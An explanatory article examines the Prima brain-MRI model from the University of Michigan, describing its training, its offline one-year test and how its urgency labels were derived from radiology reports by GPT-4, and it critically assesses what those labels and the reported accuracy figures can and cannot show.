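# How the Prima AI model predicts treatment urgency from brain MRI scans

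## How brain MRIs are read, and what the Prima study did

Prima is an artificial intelligence model that reads magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. Researchers at the University of Michigan trained it on more than two decades of scans and radiology reports from the university's hospital care, and described it in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in February 2026. Prima uses the images from one patient's scanning visit to predict which of 52 findings are present, how urgently the patient needs care and which kind of specialist they should see. A hospital could use the urgency prediction to decide which scans its radiologists read first. Without such a tool, the order depends mostly on when the scan was taken and what the referring doctor suspected beforehand.

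### From the scanner to the referring doctor

An MRI scanner makes images of soft tissue with a strong magnet and radio waves. One session produces an exam made up of several sequences, each a set of images taken with settings that bring out particular tissues or lesions. Fluid appears bright on a T2-weighted sequence. A FLAIR sequence darkens the normal fluid in and around the brain so that swelling and inflammation stand out. A diffusion-weighted sequence shows recent strokes, and a T1-weighted sequence taken after an injection of contrast agent shows many tumours. Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025), who introduced Prima in *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, worked with exams that average about 25 sequences and more than 1,000 images.

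After the scan, the scanner sends the exam to the hospital's image archive, and the exam joins the worklist, the queue of exams waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist opens it, compares it with any earlier scans and dictates a report. The report usually has sections for the clinical history, the earlier scans used for comparison, the technique and the findings, and ends with an impression, which gives the main conclusions. The referring doctor reads the report in the patient's record and decides what to do next.

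The turnaround time is the time from the scan until the report is available to the referring clinician. According to Lyu and colleagues, it depends partly on the complexity of the exam, the radiologist's workload, the need for a specialised reader and the hospital's efficiency. Reading one brain MRI normally takes minutes, but the average turnaround time at Michigan had passed two days by 2024, so almost all of that time is waiting.

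The wait does harm when a scan shows something that needs treatment and no doctor has looked at it yet. Fromson, in *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI*, the university's own account of the research, gives brain haemorrhages and strokes as examples of conditions that need immediate attention. The risk to a patient depends partly on what the doctors suspected before the scan. If someone arrives in an emergency department with sudden paralysis, the team treating them can mark the request as urgent or telephone the radiologist. An outpatient with a few weeks of headaches may have a scan that nobody considers urgent. If it shows a slow bleed pressing on the brain, the patient has probably gone home, and the exam sits in the worklist among the routine ones. The bleed can grow while the patient waits for the report, and the wait for a neurologist or neurosurgeon starts only after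 the report is finished.

Software that examined the images as soon as the scan ended could pick such a case out of the queue. Prima takes less than three seconds per exam on a single graphics processor, so computing time is no obstacle.

### How the team built Prima

Todd Hollon, a neurosurgeon, leads the Machine Learning in Neurosurgery Lab at Michigan, where the work took place. Yiwei Lyu, a doctoral student in computer science, and Samir Harake, a data scientist in the lab, are joint first authors. *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models* (2025) introduced the group's successor to Prima, NeuroVFM. AZoLifeSciences covered its publication in *Nature Medicine* in *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026).

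For most earlier brain MRI models, researchers picked out one type of sequence, such as FLAIR for finding lesions, and prepared the images beforehand. Hollon's team wanted a model that could take exams more or less as the hospital produces them. They searched Michigan's image archive for every MRI of the head, brain, eye sockets, face or neck completed by 30 May 2023, and found 279,908. They dropped 56,502 that had no radiology report, 1,744 with fewer than two usable sequences and 515 with corrupted metadata, which left 221,147 exams. These came from more than 170,000 patients, according to the paper's first preprint (Lyu, Harake and colleagues, February 2025).

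The core of Prima is an encoder, a neural network that turns the images of an exam into a list of numbers. A whole exam is too large for such a network to process at once, so the encoder starts with small blocks and builds up from them. Each block measures 32 by 32 by 4 image points, 4,096 in all, and a compression network reduces it to 256 numbers. The team trained the compression network separately to rebuild the original blocks from their compressed versions. Blocks that contain only dark background are left out.

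A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then processes the remaining blocks of one sequence together. Its input includes the position of each block and the name of the sequence, such as "Ax_T2_FLAIR", because the same brightness means different things on different sequences. It summarizes the sequence in 1,024 numbers. A smaller transformer combines the summaries of all the sequences, however many there are, into 10,240 numbers that represent the whole exam.

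The encoder still had to learn which features of the images matter. Labelling 221,147 exams by hand was not feasible, so the team used the radiologists' reports. They first had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, shorten every report to a numbered list of findings, leaving out remarks on normal structures and comparisons to earlier scans. In one of their examples, a long report on a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer had spread to his brain became four items: a metastasis in the cerebellum, loss of brain volume appropriate to his age, chronic damage from small blood vessel disease, and cysts in the sinuses.

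Training then consisted of matching. The encoder turned a batch of exams into numbers, a language network did the same for the shortened reports, and the training program computed a similarity between every exam and every report in the batch. It adjusted both networks so that each exam came out similar to its own report and dissimilar to the others. The penalty for exam *i* is

−log [ exp(*c* · *s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*c* · *s*ᵢⱼ) ]

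where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between exam *i* and report *j*, and *c* is a scaling factor that also changes during training. The penalty approaches zero when the exam's own report accounts for nearly the whole sum. The team added the same penalty computed from the side of the reports. To bring both down, the encoder's numbers have to reflect whatever in the images goes with "metastasis" or "abscess" in the text, although nobody ever marked the lesion on the scan.

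Normal exams are hard to use with this method because their reports are interchangeable. About 40% of the training exams showed no significant abnormality, so the team trained on the abnormal ones four times as often. They also added a training goal that made the encoder produce similar outputs for sequences from the same exam, which sped up training more than fivefold. The final run still took about 50 days on eight graphics processors.

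The team then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier for each kind of prediction, using the 10,240 numbers the encoder produces per exam as input.

### The one-year test

The test covered brain MRIs from 1 June 2023 to 30 May 2024, starting where the training data ended. The team applied the same filters as before and excluded no one else, which left about 29,400 exams. They had calculated that they needed at least 22,338 to show an improvement over an earlier model that separates normal from abnormal brain MRIs. Because they split the data by date, the same patient could have exams in both the training data and the test.

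The team ran Prima on stored exams and compared its predictions with answers derived from the radiologists' reports. Prima took about 75 minutes to process the whole year's exams on one graphics processor. Its predictions did not affect anyone's care or the order of the radiologists' worklist.

In the February 2025 preprint, Lyu and colleagues called their test of Prima a "prospective" study. By December they were calling it clinical and offline, although "prospective" remains in some figure captions. The word does not appear in the abstract of the journal version, *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026). The test was prospective only in the sense that the exams were newer than the training data, which is a safeguard because the model cannot have memorised them. In medicine, a prospective study normally enrols patients first and follows them as events unfold, so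 a reader may well assume that Prima was running while doctors were treating those patients. Because the test was offline, it cannot show how radiologists would respond to a score on their screens, or what would happen to a sick patient if a wrong score moved them down the queue. Lyu and colleagues place the study at the first stage, which checks baseline competence, of a proposed certification pathway for medical AI.

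The journal abstract differs from the preprints in a few other ways. It lists 29,431 exams, where both preprints list 29,435, and uses the term "AI foundation model" for Prima instead of "vision language model". More importantly, it no longer includes a claim that an offline test could not have demonstrated, that Prima can help reduce health system biases such as long turnaround times for low-resource populations.

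The team set Prima three tasks on these exams:

- **Diagnosis:** predict each of the 52 findings. The reference answer was a diagnosis label, a yes or no that a language model had extracted from the radiologist's report.
- **Prioritisation:** predict the exam's urgency level (normal, medium or high), which the team derived from the diagnosis labels.
- **Referral:** predict which neurology or neurosurgery subspecialty should see the patient.

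### AUROC and sensitivity

Many of the results are given as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen exam with a finding than to a randomly chosen exam without it. Guessing yields 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. For example, suppose two exams with a brain abscess get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three exams without one get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 83%.

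Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, and it depends on the threshold. If the model in this example flags every exam above 0.7, it catches one abscess out of two, so its sensitivity is 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, it catches both but also raises one false alarm. The AUROC is 83% in both cases, so a hospital that wants to know how many strokes an alert would miss needs the sensitivity at the threshold it will use. Lyu and colleagues treat sensitivity as the most important measure when they compare groups of patients, because they consider missing a diagnosis worse than predicting one in a healthy person.

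*Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* reports that Prima's mean AUROC across the 52 diagnoses is 92.0%, up from 90.1% in the February preprint. The preprint figure is based on the exams alone. The increase is probably because the team later gave the diagnosis classifier the patient's clinical history and the reason for the scan as well. The urgency classifier uses only the encoder's output.

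Lyu and colleagues also compared Prima with other models and training methods, all without the clinical history. When they trained Prima on the full reports instead of the shortened ones, its mean AUROC fell from 90.1% to 87.5%, because the model had picked up on features of the text unrelated to disease. A single transformer that took all the blocks of an exam at once reached 85.6%. General-purpose and medical image models did little better than guessing without further training, but when the team added a classifier trained on the Michigan exams, the best of them, BLIP-2, reached 88.0%. Much of Prima's lead over existing models seems to come from the hospital's data, and a smaller part from the design of the encoder.

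Fromson gives a different headline figure, "up to 97.5% accuracy". It most likely comes not from the one-year test but from a test on four public collections of brain scans from outside Michigan, in which Prima's sensitivity was 97.53% for gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and between 81.7% and 89.8% in the other three collections. If so, the figure is the highest of four sensitivities and doesn't account for false alarms.

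## What makes a brain scan urgent

The urgency of a case is the harm that delay would cause. To judge it, a doctor compares what will probably happen if treatment starts now with what will probably happen if it starts later. If *H*(*d*) stands for the harm to expect when treatment starts after a delay of *d* hours, the urgency over that delay is

*H*(*d*) − *H*(0)

Suppose waiting six hours for treatment would raise one patient's risk of permanent disability from 30% to 45%, while another patient's risk is 90% whether treatment starts now or in six hours. The second patient is in a worse state, but a doctor who can treat only one of them now should treat the first.

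Severity is the size of *H* itself, and the harm from a very severe disease may barely grow from one day to the next. Abnormality means only that the images differ from those of a healthy brain, and many such differences never need treatment. Diagnostic certainty is how sure the reader is of what the images show. A one-in-five chance of a brain abscess justifies an urgent phone call, while a harmless cyst gives a radiologist no reason to hurry, even when the diagnosis is certain. Of Prima's 52 diagnoses, Lyu and colleagues report the highest AUROC for high-grade gliomas, at 99.7%, and the lowest for arachnoid cysts, at 78.3%. Doctors usually have days or longer to act on either, so how well a model recognises a finding does not indicate how quickly they must respond to it.

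### How soon to treat and how soon to read

In a radiology department, "urgent" can mean that the patient needs treatment soon or that someone needs to read the scan soon. How soon the patient needs treatment depends on the disease, but the urgency of the reading also depends on what the clinicians already know and whether the report would change what they do.

A patient may need urgent treatment but not an urgent radiology report if the clinicians already know the finding. Suppose a CT scan in the emergency department shows a bleed pressing on the brain, and the neurosurgeon books an operating theatre. If the patient also has an MRI before surgery and the surgeon looks at the images at the scanner, the radiologist's formal report can wait. A report can also be urgent even if the scan turns out to be normal. When a patient wakes up with a weak arm and the stroke team is holding back a clot-dissolving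 drug until it has an answer from the MRI, the team needs that answer at once.

A worklist should be ordered by how urgently each exam needs to be read, because moving an exam up the queue only makes its report arrive sooner. Prima's urgency classifier works from the images alone, so it can at best estimate how soon the patient needs treatment. The images sometimes contain a hint of what the patient's doctors already know, such as a cavity where a surgeon removed a tumour, but they do not show whether anyone has telephoned the surgeon about a new bleed.

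### Four cases

**An acute stroke** makes a scan urgent because, in most cases, a clot is blocking an artery and brain tissue dies until blood flows again. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of its new stroke guideline, gives 4.5 hours from the onset of symptoms as the standard window for clot-dissolving drugs. Selected patients can receive them between 4.5 and 9 hours, or when the time of onset is unknown, if advanced imaging supports it. When the clot blocks the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, the guideline strongly recommends removing it through a catheter within 24 hours if the patient's symptoms are severe enough.

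Harm from delay therefore rises steeply while these treatments are still possible and more slowly afterward. A scan three hours after onset is an emergency. Five days later, a scan showing the same damage still matters because the patient needs care and protection against another stroke, but an hour's delay does much less harm. Urgency also depends on the patient's symptoms, even when the images look similar. For patients whose deficits are not disabling, such as an isolated loss of sensation, trials have not shown a benefit from clot-dissolving drugs, and the guideline recommends two antiplatelet drugs instead.

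A **glioblastoma** is among the gravest findings on a brain MRI, but surgeons normally have days to plan the operation. In *Association between time to surgery and survival*, Kanamitsu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) followed 219 patients at a Japanese university hospital. Nearly all had glioblastoma, and the rest had other gliomas of the highest grade. Patients usually had their first diagnostic MRI on the day of admission or the day after, and the median wait from admission to surgery was 8 days. Median survival was 16.3 months. After the team adjusted for the type of tumour, how much of it the surgeon removed and the patient's condition after the operation, the length of the wait did not predict survival.

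That result is weaker than it may look, because the surgeons operated first on the patients who were doing worst. Those who had surgery within three days had a median tumour volume of 51.9 cubic centimetres, against 17.1 for those who waited at least 15 days, and they were less able to look after themselves. These differences could mask some harm from waiting. Almost everyone had surgery within a month, so the data can't show the effect of a delay of several months. But in 41 patients who had a second scan before surgery, the median time for the tumour to double in volume was 27 days.

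Kanamitsu and colleagues hold that urgent surgery is necessary when a patient is deteriorating rapidly. Six of their patients arrived with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid inside the brain, and four of them had surgery within three days. Someone reading a report of glioblastoma therefore needs to know whether pressure is building up in the skull before they can judge how urgent the case is.

An arachnoid cyst is a pocket of clear fluid in the membranes around the brain. It can be several centimetres across and the most conspicuous thing on the scan, but many people who have one never notice it. Although the scan is clearly abnormal and a radiologist may be quite sure of the diagnosis, waiting a week for the report does the patient no harm. Lyu and colleagues gave arachnoid cysts a lower priority, as they did unremarkable scans. A cyst that presses on the brain or blocks the flow of fluid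 is an exception, because the pressure makes it urgent.

**A normal scan during continuous seizures.** Status epilepticus, which has the shortest time limit of the cases here, is a seizure that does not stop by itself, or a series of seizures without recovery in between. The International League Against Epilepsy's *A definition and classification of status epilepticus* defines it by two points in time, one after which a seizure counts as abnormally long and a later one after which it can injure or kill nerve cells. For convulsive seizures, Unbound Medicine's *Status Epilepticus* gives these as 5 minutes, when treatment should start, and 30 minutes, by which doctors should have the seizure under control.

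The MRI may show no sign of any of this. Pascarella, Manzo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Peri-Ictal MRI Abnormalities*, scanned 30 patients with status epilepticus at a hospital in southern Italy, either during the episode or within five days. They found changes caused by the seizures in 17 patients. The other 13 had no such changes, though some may have had old damage from a previous stroke. Earlier studies had found changes caused by seizures in 12% to 60% of patients.

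An image-based model cannot rank such an exam highly. This usually does little harm, because the team at the bedside can see the convulsions and starts treatment without waiting for a scan. According to the review *Imaging of Status Epilepticus*, MRI is mainly used to find the cause. The scan is more urgent when the patient has no convulsions and the recording of the brain's electrical activity is ambiguous, because it can then help establish whether the patient is having seizures at all.

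### Time limits in professional guidance

Radiologists had rules for urgent findings long before anyone proposed ranking exams by computer. *Actionable findings and the role of IT support* (2014), from a working group of the American College of Radiology, sets out three categories of "actionable findings", which need more than a routine report because they are urgent or unexpected.

| Category | Time limit | Type of finding | Examples |
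|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minutes | Could kill or seriously harm the patient without a prompt response | Brain haemorrhage, severe compression of the spinal cord |
| 2 | Hours | Needs specific medical or surgical treatment, but less urgently | Abscess, appendicitis, bone at risk of breaking |
| 3 | Days | Unexpected, with no immediate treatment needed, but easy to overlook | Probable cancer that poses no acute danger, cirrhosis |

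For category 1, the radiologist normally speaks to the referring doctor directly and records the time and the doctor's name, according to the College's summary *Communication of Actionable Information*. Sources differ on where suspected cancer belongs. This summary and the Dutch radiologists described below place it in category 3, but Pillar's conference report *MIR 2014* (2014), on a talk by working group member Charles Kahn, lists findings "highly suggestive of malignancy" in category 2. A newly discovered glioblastoma without dangerous pressure therefore calls for a message within days under category 3 or within hours under category 2. The 8-day median wait for surgery in Japan fits the slower limit better.

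The College's categories cover only findings that are new or significantly worse. The radiologist may not need to make a special call about a stable finding that the referring doctor already knows about, however serious the disease. Whether a finding belongs in a category therefore depends partly on what the clinicians know, not on the diagnosis alone.

The three categories are hard to apply. Visser, de Vries and Kors, in *Assessment of actionable findings in radiology reports* (2020), drew 1,000 reports at random from about 125,000 at a Dutch university hospital. Two radiologists independently assigned each report to one of the categories or to none. They agreed on 81% of the reports. The kappa coefficient, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two people always agree, was 0.62. Most disagreements were by one category, but on 40 reports the radiologists were two categories apart.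 In 26 of those, they differed over whether the referring doctor already knew about the finding. They saw only the report itself and not earlier ones, so they probably agreed less than they would in practice.

One of the two radiologists then reviewed the 325 reports with an actionable finding to judge whether the clinical context made a special message unnecessary. For example, if a doctor suspects pneumonia in a patient with fever and a cough, and the X-ray shows pneumonia, the routine report is enough. The radiologist removed 230 of the 325 findings: 146 of the 171 in category 3, 81 of the 131 in category 2, and only 3 of the 23 in category 1. This was one person's judgement, but it suggests that the diagnosis is usually enough to show that the most dangerous findings need a call, while the need for a call in category 2 depends mostly on what the referring doctor expects.

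The sample included 121 MRI reports, covering all parts of the body. Twelve of them, about a tenth, had a finding in category 1 (five reports) or category 2 (seven reports). None of the twelve came from the emergency department. The numbers are small, but they fit the concern that an urgent finding can appear in an MRI exam that nobody marked as an emergency.

The 2025 revision of the American College of Radiology's general standard, the *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, lists three situations that may call for a special message: a need for immediate or urgent intervention, a conflict with an earlier reading of the same exam, and a significant unexpected finding that may get worse if nobody acts on it. In the third situation, the patient may not need immediate attention, and the message is meant to keep the finding from getting lost. The standard sets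 no time limits in minutes or hours.

The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Alerts and notification of imaging reports* (2022), British guidance led by the Royal College of Radiologists, introduced three alert codes for the text of a report. CRITICAL is for new findings that may cause immediate or acute harm. In the brain, these include haemorrhage, acute stroke, infection, herniation (brain tissue forced out of its normal place by pressure) and a mass that significantly displaces the tissue around it. CANCER is for a new or newly recurring cancer, and ADDITION is for a correction to an earlier report that may change the patient's treatment.

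Unlike the Dutch radiologist in the second round, the Academy wants an alert even when the referring doctor expected the finding. For cancer, its reason is that people may disagree about what counts as expected. It excludes the growth of a known cancer, so a glioblastoma would trigger a CANCER alert when a radiologist first reports it, but not when a later scan shows growth, unless something on that scan is critical in its own right.

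Both CANCER and CRITICAL alerts go out as soon as the radiologist completes the report, so the speed of the alert does not distinguish a tumour that can wait a week from a bleed that needs immediate treatment. If the patient needs immediate intervention, someone should also speak to the clinical team. If nobody has acted on an alert, such as one for a new cancer, the Academy considers 48 hours a reasonable interval before escalation, though it can be shorter or longer depending on the case. The Academy also warns that outpatients with an unexpected critical finding are at higher risk of delay, and says a telephone call may be necessary for them.

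All of these limits apply only after a radiologist has looked at the images. If an exam with a haemorrhage waits in the worklist for two days and the radiologist telephones the ward three minutes after opening it, the hospital has met the American limit for category 1. The Academy recommends that departments prioritise the scanning and reporting of patients with critical conditions, but sets no deadline. A hospital that wanted to use "minutes, hours, days" as targets for its queue would have to count from the end of the scan.

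### A scale without times

Prima rates urgency as normal, medium or high. Lyu and colleagues don't attach times to these levels, but the levels are enough for sorting a worklist, since a radiologist only needs to know which exams are rated high to read them first.

An urgency scale without time limits is not enough to check whether sorting the exams achieved anything. Suppose a hospital adopts the scale and the average wait for "high" exams falls from ten hours to four. If "high" means that the patient needs a decision within minutes, four hours is still too long. If it means the same day, ten hours may already have been acceptable. Two specialists can also agree that a finding is "high" while one means within ten minutes and the other means by the end of the day. If each level had a time limit, the hospital could count how many exams exceeded it, and a doctor who disagreed with a level could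 say what was wrong with it.

The size of the steps between levels is also undefined. A high exam could be slightly more urgent than a medium one or a hundred times more, which affects how many medium exams a department should delay to read one high exam sooner. The lowest level, "normal", ordinarily describes the images, while "medium" and "high" describe how soon someone should act. A patient in status epilepticus needs emergency treatment but would be rated normal on this scale if the scan showed nothing abnormal.

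### Sorting scans into normal and abnormal

*A Deep Learning–based Model for Detecting Abnormalities on Brain MR Images* (Gauriau, Bizzo and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier neural network trained to sort brain MRIs into only two groups, "likely normal" and "likely abnormal". The researchers meant it for triage, which means sorting patients by how soon they need attention.

RSNA's *AI-based System Could Help Triage Brain MRIs* (2021) reports that the researchers came from a Boston hospital group and Dasa, a diagnostics company in Brazil. Set A had 2,839 exams from an inpatient site. Set B had 6,442 exams and set C had 1,489, both from a second institution, where most patients were outpatients. The researchers used set C only for testing. The network took one sequence from each exam, the FLAIR, reduced to 16 slices, and produced a number between 0 (normal) and 1 (abnormal).

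Four radiologists provided the reference answers by labelling each exam once from its report and once from the FLAIR images alone. They labelled an exam "likely abnormal" even if it showed only a subtle or benign change, such as the small white spots that are common in older people. The team reasoned that a triage tool should flag too many exams rather than too few.

The main result is an AUROC of 78% (95% confidence interval 75% to 80%) for the network trained on set A and tested on set C, with the reports as the reference. Training on sets A and B together raised the AUROC to 80%. With the image labels as the reference, the networks reached 83% and 82% on new exams from the institution that supplied their training data, but only 70% and 72% on exams from the other institution.

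The cut-off transferred even less well between the two sets. At 0.5, the network trained on set A caught 52% of the abnormal exams in set B. The network trained on set B caught 91% of the abnormal exams in set A but also flagged more than two thirds of the normal ones. A hospital that used either network without adjusting the cut-off could have missed about half its abnormal exams or flagged most of its normal ones.

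Sorting scans into normal and abnormal is still a sensible first step. A brain MRI is usually urgent because it shows a visible abnormality, so moving normal exams back in the queue rarely delays a patient with a dangerous finding. The target is also fairly easy to define, since the radiologists only had to decide whether a scan showed an abnormality, not how soon a doctor must act on it.

But it does not rank the abnormal exams against each other. White spots in an 80-year-old and a fresh haemorrhage get the same label, and so do a harmless cyst and an abscess. A higher number from the network only means that an exam more closely resembles the abnormal ones in its training data. Gauriau told RSNA that the team would also like to indicate, for example, whether an abnormality looks more like a tumour or like inflammation. Someone would still have to decide how long each type of abnormality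 can wait.

Using only the FLAIR sequence also limits the network. Gauriau and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss disease that does not show on FLAIR, and suggest adding diffusion-weighted images. This matters most for strokes, which in the first hours can be bright on diffusion-weighted images while the FLAIR still looks normal. Stroke teams use this mismatch to select patients for clot-dissolving drugs when the time of onset is unknown. The network could therefore label a stroke as normal while doctors still have time to treat it. Prima does not have this limitation because it takes in all the sequences of an exam.

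The largest limit of sorting exams by abnormality is how common abnormal exams are. In the test portion of set A, 423 of 575 exams (74%) were abnormal by the radiologists' broad definition. Suppose ten of every 100 such exams are urgent, about the share that Visser and colleagues found among MRI reports. In a chronological queue of 100, an urgent exam is at position 50.5 on average. If a perfect classifier moved all 74 abnormal exams to the front in order of arrival, that average would improve only to 37.5. If it could identify the ten urgent exams and move only those to the front, the average would be 5.5.

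## How the study assigned an urgency level to each exam

The Prima team took each exam's urgency level from the radiologist's written report, instead of having a doctor review the exam and judge its urgency. They did this in two steps. First, they used a keyword search and OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to turn each report into a yes or no for each of the 52 diagnoses. Then they used a fixed table to convert the diagnoses into an urgency level. The team used these levels both to train the urgency classifier and to test it. If the procedure regularly gets a certain kind of exam wrong, the training and test answers contain the same mistake, so the test cannot reveal it.

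### From the report to 52 answers

For each diagnosis, a program searched the reports for keywords. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, the program looked for subdural haematoma, a collection of blood between the brain and its tough outer membrane, by keeping only reports that contained both "subdural" and "hemat", the beginning of the American spelling. GPT-4 then answered yes or no for each of these reports, using a standard prompt that named the diagnosis and the keywords. Reports without the keywords counted as a no.

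The search saved a lot of computing, because asking 52 questions about each of the 221,147 training exams would have meant about 11.5 million questions. But keywords alone would have produced many wrong labels, since radiologists often mention a disease only to rule it out. The report on the 73-year-old man whose lung cancer had spread to his brain includes the words "without evidence for Chiari malformation", a condition in which the lowest part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. A search for "chiari" would pick out this report, and GPT-4 would have to answer no. It would also have to identify diseases that appear only in the patient's history, such as a haematoma that is already gone when the patient has a check-up scan after surgery.

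The search can also miss cases. A radiologist may call a subdural haematoma a "subdural hemorrhage" or "SDH", and neither term contains "hemat". The search would not send a report that used only these terms to GPT-4 for subdural haematoma labelling, though the report might still receive the separate label for bleeding inside the skull.

A yes-or-no label also leaves out the radiologist's doubt. A lesion with a bright rim after contrast injection may be an abscess or a malignant tumour, and a radiologist may name both and say which is more likely. Lyu and colleagues point out that many radiological diagnoses are lists of conditions that could explain the images. GPT-4's yes or no about the abscess does not show whether the radiologist was nearly certain of it or thought it a remote possibility.

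### From the answers to a level

Lyu and colleagues refer readers to a supplementary table, "Diagnosis-Referral-Priority mapping", for the full list of levels. The table also links the diagnoses to specialists. The preprints include only a few examples from it. Subdural haematomas have high priority, unlike arachnoid cysts and unremarkable scans. A figure illustrates the three levels with a normal scan, a scan showing cerebral small vessel disease, and a scan showing a subdural haematoma no more than a few weeks old. In the text, Lyu and colleagues do not say who chose the levels, or whether a second doctor would have chosen the same ones.

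The medium example, small vessel disease, is surprising because a doctor would rarely need to hear about it the same day. It is gradual damage to the brain's smallest arteries, which is common in older people and can affect their health over the years. The 73-year-old man had it too, and his radiologist attributed it to his age. If small vessel disease is typical of the medium level, "medium" means something closer to "abnormal" than to "fairly urgent".

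The levels of the test exams can be counted from the study's results:

| Urgency level | Exams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12,027 | 41% |
| Medium | 10,011 | 34% |
| High | 7,400 | 25% |

A quarter is a large share for the highest level. In the Dutch sample of radiology reports, about a tenth of the MRI reports had a finding that needed a response within minutes or hours. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the Dutch reports covered all parts of the body and Michigan's hospital treats many patients with serious brain disease. But the share would also be large if the table rates a disease as high even when the patient's doctors have known about it for months.

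Many exams have more than one diagnosis, and the text does not say how the team combined them. The simplest rule would give the exam the level of its most urgent diagnosis:

level of exam = max { *T*(*d*) : the answer for diagnosis *d* is yes }

where *T*(*d*) is the level of diagnosis *d* in the table, and an exam with 52 noes is normal. Under this rule, the man with the metastasis would get whatever level the table gives to metastases, and his small vessel disease would make no difference unless it ranked higher.

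Under such a rule, a wrong yes can only raise an exam's level, and the risk adds up across diagnoses. Suppose 15 of the 52 diagnoses are high, and GPT-4 wrongly answers yes to each in 1% of exams, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%, of the exams that should be normal or medium would end up as high. The keyword search keeps the real figure down, because most reports don't mention most of the diagnoses. A wrong no often has less effect. For example, a large haematoma may also push the brain to one side, which has its own label, "midline shift". If both are high in the table and GPT-4 missed only the haematoma, the exam would still be high.

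### Whether the reports and GPT-4 are right

The team tested whether Prima could predict the urgency level given in the table. University of Michigan Health's *An AI model that can read and diagnose a brain MRI in seconds* says that Prima "predicted how urgently a patient required treatment". The table's level is the same as the patient's actual urgency only if the radiologist's report is right, GPT-4 read it correctly, the 52 diagnoses cover whatever makes a brain scan urgent, and the diagnosis determines the urgency.

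The reports are the least doubtful part of this process. Lyu and colleagues cite studies that put the accuracy of expert neuroradiologists above 94%, but the remaining errors still matter for a triage tool. If a radiologist overlooks a small bleed, the report doesn't mention it, the label for that finding is "no", and the exam may be rated normal. If Prima then detects the bleed and rates the exam high, that rating counts as a mistake. So the test can't show whether Prima would catch urgent findings that radiologists miss.

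To check GPT-4, the team compared its answers with those of one expert in neuroradiology, a co-author of the study, on five diagnoses: meningioma, brain abscess, acute ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery), Chiari malformation and arachnoid cyst. They agreed on 94.0% of the reports on average. These are the counts for three of the five, with 100 reports each:

| Diagnosis | Both yes | Only expert yes | Only GPT-4 yes | Both no | Agreement |
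|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute ischaemic stroke | 47 | 1 | 5 | 47 | 94% |
| Brain abscess | 30 | 2 | 2 | 66 | 96% |
| Chiari malformation | 23 | 0 | 6 | 71 | 94% |

The agreement is good, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 for stroke and 0.91 for abscess. The two Dutch radiologists who sorted reports by urgency reached only 0.62. Deciding whether a report describes an abscess is evidently easier than judging its urgency, which is a good reason to leave only the first task to a language model.

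GPT-4 agreed with the expert more often on abscesses than on strokes, but it missed a larger share of the abscesses (2 of 32, compared with 1 of 48 strokes). Most of its mistakes on strokes were false positives. It answered yes on 5 of the 52 reports in which the expert saw no acute stroke. The study does not describe these five reports, but GPT-4 may have mistaken old strokes for new ones.

The effect of such mistakes depends on how common strokes are in the reports GPT-4 normally receives. The team does not explain how it picked the 100 reports, but almost half of them described an acute stroke. That is probably more than usual, because radiologists often mention strokes only to rule them out, as in the report on the 73-year-old man. If 1,000 reports contained the keywords for stroke and 100 of them described an acute one, GPT-4 would find about 98 of the 100 at the rates in the table,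 but it would also answer yes on about 87 of the other 900. Nearly half of the stroke labels would then be wrong. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only five errors, but it shows that 94% agreement in a balanced sample does not mean that 94% of the yes labels are correct.

Lyu and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy as comparable to that of expert annotators. The check used only one expert, so it can't show how often two experts would agree. It covered only five of the 52 diagnoses and no type of haemorrhage, which means it left out subdural haematoma, the study's own example of a high-priority finding. If the 100 reports came from those that had already passed the keyword search, the check also didn't cover the cases that the search missed.

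### Urgent findings outside the list

The team chose the 52 diagnoses to be diverse and clinically useful, and to show what Prima can learn from a hospital's data. They did not try to list everything that makes a brain scan urgent. Many of these diagnoses are rarely urgent, such as loss of brain volume or an arachnoid cyst. Some are signs of earlier treatment, such as a catheter or a surgical opening in the skull.

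The list omits several emergencies. The only infections on it are brain abscess and viral encephalitis, so bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, has no label. There is also no label for a clot in the large veins that drain the brain, or for a tear in the wall of a neck artery, which can cause a stroke.

If a report describes only a finding of this kind, all 52 answers are no, just as they are for a healthy brain, so the exam presumably counts as normal. Some exams with such a finding will also show something on the list. A clot in the veins, for example, can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain, and both are listed. The exams most likely to be wrongly counted as normal are those from the early stage of a disease, before such damage appears, when treatment may also do the most good.

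Someone could fairly easily estimate how often this happens by reading the reports of a few hundred exams with the level "normal" and counting the urgent findings. Lyu and colleagues do not report such a check.

### One diagnosis, different degrees of urgency

The same disease can be an emergency in one patient and routine in another, so some exams would get the wrong urgency level even if the list and the labels were perfect.

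The table can assign the wrong urgency level even when the scan is read and labelled correctly. For example, two patients may both have a subdural haematoma. One fell this morning, and fresh blood is collecting over the brain. The other fell two months ago. Doctors found a thin haematoma then and decided to leave it alone, and today's scan is a planned check that shows it shrinking. The first patient may need surgery within hours, while the second could wait a week for the report without harm. Both reports contain "subdural" and "hemat", and GPT-4 correctly answers yes for both, so the table rates both exams as high, which is wrong for the second patient.

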